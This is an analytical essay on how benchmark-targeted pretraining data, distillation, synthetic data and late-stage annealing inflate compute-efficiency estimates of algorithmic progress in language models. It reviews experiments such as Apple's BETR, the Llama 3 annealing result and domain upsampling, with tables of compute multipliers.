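On a multiple-choice benchmark, weak models score close to chance over a wide range of compute, so the curve of score against compute is almost flat there. Data that teaches a small model how to answer such questions can raise its score above chance. Measured at a threshold just above chance, this gain will appear as a very large saving in compute.

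Taken literally, the regression gives an absurd result in this region. If chance is 25% and θ is 6 points, it predicts that every newer model will score at least 31%, however little compute was used to train it. At a threshold of 30%, the multiplier would be infinite. In practice, targeted data can move the point of emergence. If that point falls from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP and the slope stays the same, the multiplier is 10 at every threshold on the rising part of the curve.

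Shifts of this size do occur. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained older models on up to 64,000 practice questions, the estimated point of emergence on MMLU fell from 1.3 × 10^22 to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also reports that training on a task moves this point, but does not establish why. The training may speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability the model already had.

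### Effects that shrink with model size

The formula 10^(d/a) assumes that targeted data adds the same number of points to small and large models. Larger models may gain less from it, because they have already learned the relevant skills from ordinary text. In that case, the score curves with and without targeted data converge as models grow, and the compute multiplier depends on the score threshold at which it is measured.

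In another invented example, a model trained with the old recipe starts to score above chance (25%) at 10^22 FLOP and gains 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute. With targeted data, the model starts to score above chance at 10^21 FLOP but gains only 8 points with each tenfold increase. The targeted data therefore adds 8 points at 10^22 FLOP, 4 points at 10^23 and nothing at 10^24.

| Threshold | Compute with the old recipe | Compute with targeted data | Apparent multiplier |
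|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 9.1 |
| 29% | 2.2 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 6.8 |
| 41% | 2.2 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.2 |
| 49% | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 |

Two analysts could study the same models and report a ninefold saving or none at all, depending on the threshold they chose.

Improvements in architecture, such as the move from LSTMs to Transformers, seem to save more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a decade of algorithmic progress might yield only a 20× gain in compute efficiency for a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, compared with 22,000× in an earlier estimate that did not account for scale. If targeted data mostly helps small models, a low threshold will give too much weight to the data and too little to the architecture.

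### Where the straight line fails

The linear regression explains at least 90% of the variation in scores on both MMLU and GSM8K for the models of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. The linear trend cannot continue indefinitely, because no model can score above 100%, and errors in the answer key often lower the practical maximum.

Zhang and colleagues instead use an S-shaped curve,

score = y₀ + L · σ(u + βz),

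where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest score, L is the distance from the lowest score to the highest, and u and β set the curve's position and steepness. The function σ is the same S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues use. The curve is nearly straight in the middle, but its slope approaches zero at both ends.

If scores run from 0 to 100% and β is 1.5, a 5-point rise corresponds to 1.4 times the compute when it is from 50% to 55%, but 3.1 times when it is from 90% to 95%. Applying the slope from the middle of the curve to scores near the top would therefore seriously underestimate the apparent saving. If the old recipe's scores level off below the threshold, no amount of compute will reach it, so no multiplier can be calculated.

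Targeted data can also add fewer points near the maximum score, which has the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues' capability scale corrects for the curvature but not for benchmark-targeted training.

### Compute that 6ND leaves out

A separate bias comes from the computation by other models that C ≈ 6ND leaves out. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the full cost. Using the same rough approximation as 6ND, it is

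C_total ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T,

where N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens on which each trains. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's predictions for the student's data, and the teacher's own training.

For a hypothetical student with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 6 × 10^21 FLOP. If the teacher has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, its predictions add 2 × 10^22 FLOP and its training adds 1.2 × 10^23. The total is about 24 times the 6ND figure for the student. If the teacher's training compute is divided among 20 such students, the total for each is still about 5 times that figure.

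According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting only DistilBERT's training gives an apparent saving of about 33×. Including BERT's training brings the total to at least 103% of the compute used to train BERT, so there is no saving. The 33× figure also overstates the saving at equal performance, because BERT could probably have reached 97% of its final performance with less than its full training.

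Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question being asked. A developer who already has a suitable teacher saves compute by using it to train a good small model. But Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total compute. Distillation also does not extend the frontier in the way that effective compute might suggest. As Epoch AI notes in its essay on software progress, a laboratory whose largest training run used 10^25 FLOP cannot use distillation to get more capability out of another run of that size.

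The European Union's guidelines include the original model's compute when assessing a distilled model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

Synthetic text similarly requires hidden compute, since another model must generate it. Epoch AI estimates that generating the text for Microsoft's phi-4 used compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, and considers this a relatively extreme case. That figure excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o, which generated the text. The rewritten web pages and generated questions in the Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 mixtures also required this kind of hidden compute.

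Leaving out a teacher model's compute does not affect the inflation ratio, because it raises the on-target and off-target multipliers by the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. A model trained on synthetic exam questions can therefore have an inflation ratio of one and still appear to have used far less compute than it did.

Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data for this reason. Epoch AI's standard compute estimates still exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, so part of the problem remains. But uncounted compute is unlikely to explain all of the measured progress. According to Epoch AI's essay, some studies tried to exclude both distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

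## Experiments that select pretraining data to match benchmarks

To measure on-target and off-target multipliers, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different text. A team at Apple did this with more than 500 models for *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. The team selected the pages most similar to benchmark questions from large collections of web pages, rather than writing practice questions. It then compared models trained on those pages with models trained on other selections from the same collections.

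### Ranking web pages by similarity to benchmark questions

The method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), uses an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers applied this model to a sample of 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of the collection, and to more than 14,000 benchmark questions with their answers. The questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, except for Lambada, which has only a test set. For Lambada, they used a third of the test set for selection and scored models on the rest.

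For each question, they then ranked the sampled documents by similarity. The score of document j is

S_j = max_i v(r_ij),

where r_ij is the document's rank for question i and v is a function that gives higher values to better ranks. Only the best rank counts, so a page about volcanoes can score highly because it is very close to one geology question, even if it is unlike all the others. To reach the top 10% of scores, a document had to be among the 200 or so closest to some question. Even these documents were far from being copies. Their similarity to the question was typically about 0.5, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

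These scores cover only the sample, so the team trained a simple word-based classifier to recognise high-scoring documents, ran it on the whole collection and kept the top tenth by token count.

Most of BETR's gain came from matching individual benchmark questions. In trial runs with a 7-billion-parameter model and 140 billion tokens, the average score on ten targeted benchmarks was 56.0% with unfiltered text and 62.2% with BETR. When the team replaced all the questions with a single average embedding, the score was 58.3%, so general resemblance to the benchmarks accounted for little more than a third of the gain.

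### Savings on the targeted benchmarks

Four of the ten benchmarks are MMLU, HellaSwag and the two parts of ARC. The other six are PIQA (practical knowledge about physical objects), SciQ (school science), TriviaQA and WebQuestions (general facts), Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what a word such as "it" refers to). The team selected text from two collections. DCLM-RefinedWeb has 24 trillion tokens of lightly filtered web text. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion of text that a language model had rewritten.

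For each dataset, the researchers trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They fitted one curve that predicts a model's error on the correct answers from its size and number of training tokens, and another that converts this error into a benchmark score. Combining the two gives a curve of score against compute for each dataset. They then averaged the compute gap between two datasets' curves, over the scores that both reach, to get a single multiplier. This average does not show whether the gap changes with scale.

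To reach the same average score on DCLM-RefinedWeb, models trained on data chosen by DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, needed 1.8 times as much compute as models trained on the targeted data. On Nemotron-CC, they needed 2.5 times as much with DCLM-Baseline and 2.8 times as much with NVIDIA's own high-quality selection. Models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much on both collections.

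The multipliers behind the average vary widely between benchmarks. The table gives them relative to unfiltered text on Nemotron-CC. The middle column comes from a second version of the dataset, for which the team targeted 39 benchmarks, none of them among the ten in the table.

| Benchmark | Targeting these ten | Targeting 39 others | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.4 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
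| PIQA | 9.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.2 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| SciQ | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| MMLU | 5.2 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Lambada | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| TriviaQA | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| WebQuestions | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| WinoGrande | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average score | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

An analyst measuring progress on ARC-Easy would conclude that this change of data alone cut the compute required by a factor of ten, but on WinoGrande the same analyst would find a reduction of less than a factor of two. The Apple team suggests that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents, as school science is. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a word like "it" refers to, and almost any text can teach that skill, so there is less to select.

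For the scaling curves, the team scored MMLU in cloze format because scores in the lettered format rose too irregularly to fit a curve. The MMLU figure therefore does not come from practice with lettered options.

In separate runs that used the lettered format, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of unfiltered DCLM-RefinedWeb text scored 27.4% on MMLU, barely above guessing, while a model of the same size trained on targeted text scored 48.9%. After ten times as many tokens, the scores were 54.6% and 62.6%. The gap shrank from 21.5 points to 8, as one would expect if selection mainly lowers the compute at which scores begin to rise.

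### Results on tests outside the target

The central result comes from larger models, each with about 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The team tested them on the ten benchmarks and on the 39 others, which cover reading comprehension, common sense, factual knowledge, language, and symbolic problems such as arithmetic and logic.

| Training data | Ten benchmarks | 39 others |
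|---|---|---|
| **DCLM-RefinedWeb** | | |
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| **Nemotron-CC** | | |
| Unfiltered | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| Targeting the ten | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| Targeting the 39 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the model trained to do well on the ten benchmarks beat DCLM-Baseline by 1.7 points on those ten but trailed it by 2.1 points on the other 39 tests. On Nemotron-CC, it led by 1.6 points on the ten and trailed by 1.9 on the rest. Relative to this baseline, the off-target multiplier is therefore below one, and the ten benchmarks rank the targeted data and DCLM-Baseline in the opposite order from the other 39 tests.

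Chance is unlikely to explain the gain on the ten tests. When the team repeated a smaller run ten times, the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. The team reports no standard deviation for the other 39 tests, which fall into five groups. But the targeted model did worse than DCLM-Baseline in all five groups when the training data came from DCLM-RefinedWeb, and in four of the five when it came from Nemotron-CC.

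DCLM-Baseline may have had an advantage on the 39 tests, however. Its developers chose the examples for their classifier by testing candidates against benchmarks, and the Apple team took those tests from the same project's evaluation suite. A comparison with unfiltered text avoids this problem. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, targeting the ten benchmarks raised their average by 3.2 points but left the average on the other tests unchanged at 44.2. On Nemotron-CC, it raised the average on the ten by 2.6 points and on the others by 3.5, which is good evidence of a general improvement.

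The unchanged average on DCLM-RefinedWeb combines gains and losses. Compared with unfiltered text, the targeted data raised language understanding from 44.2 to 47.7 and factual knowledge from 34.7 to 35.8, but lowered symbolic problem-solving from 22.5 to 20.8. Fifteen of the 39 tests are symbolic, so the losses on them cancelled the gains elsewhere. With fewer arithmetic and logic tests among the 39, the same model would have shown a general benefit and therefore a lower inflation ratio.

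Selecting text for one benchmark at a time produced much more lopsided models. In the 140-billion-token runs on DCLM-RefinedWeb, text chosen for TriviaQA raised the TriviaQA score from 33.7 to 48.8, while text chosen for PIQA lowered it to 17.3. Text chosen for HellaSwag left the MMLU score at 28.7. Half of the ten single-benchmark models had a lower average score than the unfiltered model. But selecting for one benchmark could also raise scores on related ones. Text chosen for ARC-Easy brought the MMLU score to 48.1, almost as high as with text chosen for all ten benchmarks.

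In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), researchers at ByteDance and two American universities retested BETR as a baseline for their own selection method. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. BETR beat randomly chosen text by an average of 3.9 points when they trained a separate model for each of six benchmarks and scored it only on that benchmark. When they trained a single model on a mix with equal shares of text selected for each benchmark, BETR did 0.5 points worse than random text.

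This result shows that a gain from targeting several benchmarks at once depends on how the developer combines them. It does not contradict Apple's result, because the merging procedure was cruder than Apple's joint ranking and the models were much smaller. The ByteDance group's own method, which compares a model's internal activity as it processes each text, still gained 2.7 to 3.6 points with the same simple merging.

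### Varied targets and general gains

The version that targeted the 39 benchmarks provides the strongest evidence that targeting can improve general capability. At the larger scale, it scored slightly higher than DCLM-Baseline on the ten benchmarks it did not target, by 0.2 points on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 0.7 on Nemotron-CC. Over the whole range of compute, its multiplier relative to unfiltered text was about 3 on both collections, while DCLM-Baseline's was 2.6 on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 1.9 on Nemotron-CC. The team did not adjust this version in response to its scores on the ten untargeted benchmarks.

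The researchers added benchmarks to the target in two random orders. Scores on the ten held-out benchmarks barely changed as the number of targets rose from one to five, then improved steadily as it rose to 39. The pattern was the same in both orders and on both collections. Someone who wants a broadly capable model can therefore use benchmarks to identify useful text, provided the benchmarks are numerous and varied.

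Data selection can improve the average score on held-out benchmarks while causing large losses on some of them. Judged by the average score on the ten benchmarks, targeting them directly gave a compute multiplier of 4.7, about 1.6 times the 3.0 from targeting the 39. The difference varied by benchmark. Direct targeting had no advantage on MMLU. On PIQA, it gave a 9.5-fold compute saving, while targeting the 39 required about two and a half times as much compute as training on unfiltered text. Targeting the 39 also hurt performance on HellaSwag.

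The held-out benchmarks resemble the ones used to select the data. The 39 benchmarks and the ten have no questions in common, but both sets consist largely of short English questions with a known answer, and they share several subjects. The result shows transfer from some benchmarks to others, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks such as writing a report or maintaining a large program.

Other selection experiments suggest the same conclusion but vary in how they check for side effects. *DAiSy* (2026) tested a method that updates its choice of data during training. Selecting text similar to high-quality educational web pages, with no benchmark questions in the target, improved benchmark scores but slightly worsened the prediction of general web text. Selecting by similarity alone worsened that prediction severely. A target drawn evenly from 16 web topics gave no improvement of any kind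 over random text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used a filter whose target came from the tasks used for testing, and describes the resulting gains as an upper bound under a known target, not as generalisation to unseen tasks.

### Leaked questions and ordinary quality filters

Two checks suggest that BETR does not work by finding leaked test questions on the web. Removing text that overlapped with the ten test sets lowered the average score only from 62.5 to 62.3. Choosing text by similarity to the test questions instead of the training questions changed it from 62.3 to 62.4. Both differences are within the noise. However, the removal relied on matching word sequences, and the team did not attempt it on Nemotron-CC, where it would have missed rewritten text.

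Leakage is a wider concern for filters of this kind, because if benchmark questions have leaked into a web collection, filtering will leave them as a larger share of what remains. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, mixed benchmark questions into a large set of documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. In general, the classifiers that made training most efficient also ranked the benchmark questions highest, and this was clearest for the DCLM classifier.

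Even without leaks, an ordinary "quality" filter may be a form of indirect targeting. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) examined the usual procedure, in which a classifier learns to distinguish a small set of good text from ordinary web pages and then picks the pages that most resemble the good set. They trained models with 350 million parameters and found that scores on ARC-Easy generally rose as the selection became stricter. But for several choices of the good set, the models did not get better at predicting the good text itself, and with very strict selection some predicted it less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

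Nait Saada and colleagues argue that the classifier favours text that is unlike most of the web, not just text that is like the good set, so it singles out a part of the good set that happens to resemble common benchmarks. When they used ARC-Easy questions as the good set, ARC-Easy scores rose the most. They conclude that such filters mainly align training with evaluations, although they credit the filters with removing bad text at scale.

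Apple's multiplier of 1.8 for explicit targeting over DCLM-Baseline probably understates the full effect of targeting, because DCLM-Baseline's developers had already tuned its filter on benchmarks. The multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text overstates the effect, because part of that gain comes from removing low-quality text.

### Filtering and model size

Strict selection helps small training runs more than large ones. The Apple team trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC tokens, as ranked by similarity to the ten benchmarks. The best share grew with compute, roughly as

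F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25,

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is training compute in FLOP. Among the four options, the top 3% was best at 10^20 FLOP, the top 10% at around 10^22 and the top 30% at 10^23.

The last of these figures is an extrapolation, since the curves are based on models trained with at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The trend was also weaker on DCLM-RefinedWeb, where the predicted best share at 10^23 FLOP was still 10%. The formula also assumes that model size grows with the number of tokens. When the team held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only added tokens, the best share grew much more slowly, rising from the top 3% to the top 10% as training went on but not reaching 30% at any budget below 10^24 FLOP.

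That last case resembles how developers now train small models. They use far more tokens than would be efficient for the training run alone, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. Such models probably keep benefiting from narrow selection for a long time. They are also the models most likely to set the low-compute records on which some estimates of algorithmic progress rely. However, the supply of highly relevant text is limited. A tenth of Nemotron-CC is only about 630 billion tokens, so a developer who wants to train on many trillions must either accept less relevant text or repeat the most relevant text.

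In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether large models need filtered data at all. They drew a small random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and trained models on the whole sample or on filtered parts of it, repeating the text many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, always did better with any of four common filters than with the whole sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filters tested. Large models even learned something useful from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

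From experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would overtake one standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They measured success mainly by loss on three text collections, two of them educational or synthetic, rather than by benchmark scores. Their results support the view that filtering becomes less valuable with scale, but it still saves compute in any run that developers can afford today.

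The benefit of selecting data may last longer when the target differs from ordinary training text. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two effects of selection. Acceleration means reaching the same performance with less data, and it fades as training continues. Advancement means a better result even with unlimited data. They prove, in an idealised setting, that selection can bring advancement only if the ordinary training text differs from the target, and that otherwise it can only bring acceleration.

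Their experiments are consistent with this. They continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 3 billion tokens selected from 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. When the selection target was more web pages of the same kind, their best method averaged 17.5% on eight mathematics and science benchmarks, about the same as training on all 5 billion tokens. Changing only the target, to collections of mathematics problems with solutions, raised the average to 31.3%. Compared with training on the full set of pages, the GSM8K score rose from 4.3% to 21.2%, and the score on MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, rose from 39.4% to 70.2%.

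The score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, by contrast, rose only from 20.4% to 20.8%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was too weak for this test to show whether its wider knowledge had changed. The jump in word problems, the skill being targeted, still clearly came from the choice of target alone.

Exam questions differ from average web text, so selecting data to match benchmarks is the kind of selection from which Wang and colleagues expect lasting gains. If targeted text raises the highest score a model can reach, models trained without it will never reach the highest thresholds, however large they are. The evidence so far comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and in one of Wang and colleagues' tests the gain from matching the target shrank as the model grew, though it remained large.

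### Data and model design from 2019 to 2025

BETR measures the effect of one change in data. In 2026, researchers tried to measure how much of the progress over several years came from data and how much from model design and training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models using combinations of these recipes and collections at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on the ten OLMES benchmarks, which are fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice.

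At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 collection to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The annual gains were 1.51× from data and 1.24× from recipes.

When the researchers changed the recipe and the collection together, they found a compute saving of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Multiplying the separate savings of 12.0× and 3.7× would give about 44×. The gap is surprising because the benchmark scores were close to additive. At 3 × 10^18 FLOP, adding a fixed number of points for each recipe to a fixed number for each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. The conversion from points to compute is evidently unreliable here, so the two separate factors are better evidence of which source of progress was larger than of how large each was.

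The most informative result about targeting is that models trained on the Pile did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, even though the Pile is far more diverse. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including medical and scientific papers, computer code, court opinions, patents and parliamentary debates, while OpenWebText contains only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The researchers were not surprised, since a patent or a piece of code may do little to help a model answer everyday multiple-choice questions in English. They expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText in larger runs, partly because OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens.

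Apple's experiments fit this explanation. Selecting text that resembled GitHub code or arXiv papers lowered the average score on the ten benchmarks from 56.0 to about 52.5. Using Wikipedia as the target made no difference, while using a set of mathematics exercises raised the average to 60.4. On tests of this kind, a shift toward text that is useful to programmers and scientists appears as a decline, so measured progress in data depends as much on the tests as on the data.

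The researchers who ran the grid expect that benchmarks for coding or problem-solving would have produced very different numbers and favored different ways of preparing data. Recent collections also owe much of their advantage to classifiers that predict which text will improve a model's performance, which developers usually judge by benchmarks. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore be specific to tests like those in OLMES, but the experiment included no off-target tasks that would show how much.

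Its small scale is another reason for caution. A run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 4 million times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B did, and small models have little capacity to spare for useless text. Better recipes may matter more in large runs, where many of them keep training stable or make it feasible at all, and a comparison at 10^19 FLOP does not measure that benefit. The grid also omits synthetic data and expert-written text, both of which are now used in targeted mixtures.

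The Apple team tested BETR only on English web text, without code, and did not check whether the differences between its models survived post-training. In both projects, each model trained on one selection of text throughout training. Developers such as the Olmo 3 team instead save much of their targeted data for a short final stage, where the multipliers could be quite different.

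## Experiments on the final stage of training

Researchers have studied late-stage data by moving the same text to different points in a training run and by changing only the last stage. A few billion tokens of mathematics or code near the end can raise scores in those subjects by ten points or more. Scores on other tests usually change much less, and some fall.

### Why late data counts for more

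A finished model retains some training batches better than others. Most developers use an optimiser called AdamW, which adjusts the parameters after each batch and also shrinks them slightly, a step known as weight decay. The shrinking gradually erases old updates. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, treat the final parameters as a weighted sum of all the updates, where the update at step i has the weight

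c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ).

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of weight decay and T is the last step. An update made at a higher learning rate starts with more weight, and weight decay removes some of that weight at every later step. If the learning rate is constant and ηλ equals 10/T, the last tenth of the updates carries about 63% of the total weight. If the learning rate instead falls to zero, the last updates carry almost none.

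The weights alone do not determine what a model keeps from each batch, because later training changes the rest of the network, and an early update may no longer suit it. To measure what a model has kept, Bergsma and colleagues run the finished model over its own training batches in their original order and record its error on each. They call the result a training re-evaluation curve. The error on early batches is close to the error on unseen text, and the error is lowest on batches from one stretch, usually late in training. The team measured about 600 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The shape depended mainly on the learning rate schedule and on how quickly old updates faded, and much less on model size, so a developer can predict it before training.

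To test whether the low point of the curve is the best place for special data, the team trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a code-rich mixture. Each model received the code-rich data in a different tenth of its training. Under all three learning rate schedules, the models that received it where the curve was lowest best predicted new text from that mixture. They also did better than models that received it evenly throughout training. Reordering the data therefore improved the result without changing the tokens or compute.

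The code-rich text sometimes worked best before the end of training. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The text worked best just before that drop, even though the error on new batches fell fastest after it. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the curve turned upwards shortly before the last step.

Bergsma and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model with 3.9 billion parameters. They continued its training for 18 billion tokens and inserted 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-rich text either halfway through or at the end. Inserting the text halfway through worked better at all three learning rates they tried, although the differences were small. All of these tests measured how well the model predicted text, not how many benchmark questions it answered correctly.

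In a related test, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares benchmark scores under two learning-rate schedules, one that falls gradually throughout training and one that stays high and drops only in the last 10%. The choice of schedule alone made little difference. Adding more curated data in the last 10% slightly lowered the score under the gradual schedule, but under the late-drop schedule it produced the best score of the four runs. The developers suspect that the gradual schedule's learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture.

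Data added late in training may also help because the model is by then ready for harder material. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) resumed training from points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a run and gave the model extra examples of different kinds. The most useful examples were those a reference model had learned at around the same stage, so the best data changed as training progressed.

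### The Llama 3 result

Meta annealed two of its Llama 3 models on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. It reported strong gains on the matching tests for the 8-billion-parameter model and none for the 405-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that the larger model had already learned the math skills from ordinary text.

Bergsma and colleagues offer a different explanation. The 405B model's learning rate fell from 8 × 10^−7 to zero over the last 40 million tokens. Each batch had 16 million tokens, so this period lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate that was already tiny. By the formula above, these steps would have had almost no effect on the final model.

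Given this calculation, the 405B result is weak evidence that large models gain nothing from targeted data. They may still gain less than small models. The team did not repeat the experiment with a longer annealing period, so it is unclear whether the bias from targeted data extends to frontier models.

### Domain upsampling

In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) introduced domain upsampling, which gives specialised sources a larger share of the data at the end of training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. For the last 200 billion, they removed the least filtered web text and raised specialised sources such as Wikipedia and mathematics from 7% to 35% of the data, and code from 22% to 35%. A control model kept the original mixture for all 1 trillion tokens, so both models used the same compute.

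The team also trained a model on the old mixture for only 500 billion tokens, which gives a rough estimate of how much scores rise with compute. The compute multipliers in the table come from applying this estimate to the gains from upsampling. Scores for groups of tests are measured relative to chance, so random guessing scores zero.

| Test | 0.5 trillion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 1 trillion with upsampling | Implied multiplier |
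|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.2 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 29.4 | 37.0 | 45.5 | 2.1 |
| World knowledge | 39.3 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 2.0 |
| MMLU | 24.7 | 35.7 | 42.6 | 1.5 |
| Common sense | 30.5 | 38.4 | 42.6 | 1.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.5 | 61.5 | 60.1 | none |
| HumanEval | 18.0 | 17.2 | 23.4 | none |

The multipliers are rough because each slope comes from only two models. The MMLU multiplier is probably too high, since the smaller run scored no better than chance and scores may have started to rise only after that point. On HumanEval, the score fell when the tokens doubled, so the 6-point gain from upsampling can't be converted into an equivalent amount of extra training. Even so, most of the gains are broad. Upsampling helped with reading and common sense, which were not obvious targets, but its multiplier on GSM8K was more than twice its multiplier on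 common sense.

Blakeney and colleagues say that the upsampled model is comparable to Llama 2 7B at about half the training compute. This holds for their overall average (39.3 against 37.1 for Llama 2), but Llama 2 scores higher on MMLU (45.5 to 42.6) and world knowledge (50.9 to 44.2). The control model also scored slightly higher than Llama 2 on GSM8K and beat it on HumanEval, so upsampling explains only part of the apparent reduction in compute.

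The best length for the stage depended on the benchmark. GSM8K and HumanEval scores kept rising as the team extended upsampling from 5% to 30% of training, while MMLU peaked at 10% and the overall average at 20%. A developer who measures only mathematics and code would therefore choose a longer stage than one who wants the highest overall average.

The team then repeated the 10% version without the mathematics sources. HumanEval rose slightly, but MMLU fell from 43.2 to 29.7 and reading comprehension from 43.4 to 26.5, both well below the control. Blakeney and colleagues conclude that the model gets most of its mathematical knowledge and reasoning from these sources. Losing mathematical ability alone would hardly explain such a large drop in reading comprehension. The model may have learned something more general from the mathematics sources, or they may have contained question formats that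 also appear in the tests.

Upsampling does not always work. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, compares four data mixtures for the last 10% of training with a baseline that kept the original mixture. The test models had 2.7 billion parameters and trained on about 54 billion tokens.

| Mixture in the last 10% | Arabic average | English average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
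| Original (28% Arabic, 20% mathematics) | 42.5 | 47.5 | 3.4 |
| 80% Arabic | 43.0 | 47.0 | 2.4 |
| 80% mathematics | 41.4 | 46.6 | 3.3 |
| Chosen mixture (20% Arabic, 40% mathematics) | 42.7 | 47.7 | 2.4 |

The developers report improvements of 5% to 9% in Arabic, English and mathematics, but in these results the chosen mixture gained about 0.2 points or less in each language and lost a point in mathematics. Even a mixture with 80% mathematics did not raise the GSM8K score. The models were probably too weak for any improvement to show up on GSM8K, and the original mixture already contained a lot of mathematics. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about larger models, but it shows that a high share of mathematics late in training can lower other scores by about a point without a visible gain.

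### Question format in the Marin experiments

Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments and mistakes, tested data for the last stage of training an 8-billion-parameter model. In short runs like those of the Olmo 3 team, it trained the model on about 70% ordinary web text and 30% text from a source under test. Sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers made the model better at predicting similar text but worse at benchmark tasks. The Marin team attributes the worse benchmark results to these sources containing fewer multiple-choice questions and similar examples than the wider web.

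Task scores improved only when the team replaced half of the test source with Flan, the templated benchmark examples that the Olmo 3 team also used. However, a mixture of 70% web text and 30% Flan did worse than web text alone, so improvement seemed to require both new content and practice with the format.

*Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, another report on the same model, tests the effect of format more directly. The researchers selected web pages relevant to the science subjects in MMLU and rewrote some of them as questions and answers. After 50 billion tokens of annealing, models trained on the two mixtures with rewritten pages scored about two points higher on MMLU science than a control given only ordinary web text. Rewriting also reduced the amount of specialised data needed, as 15 billion specialised tokens with questions did about as well as 40 billion without.

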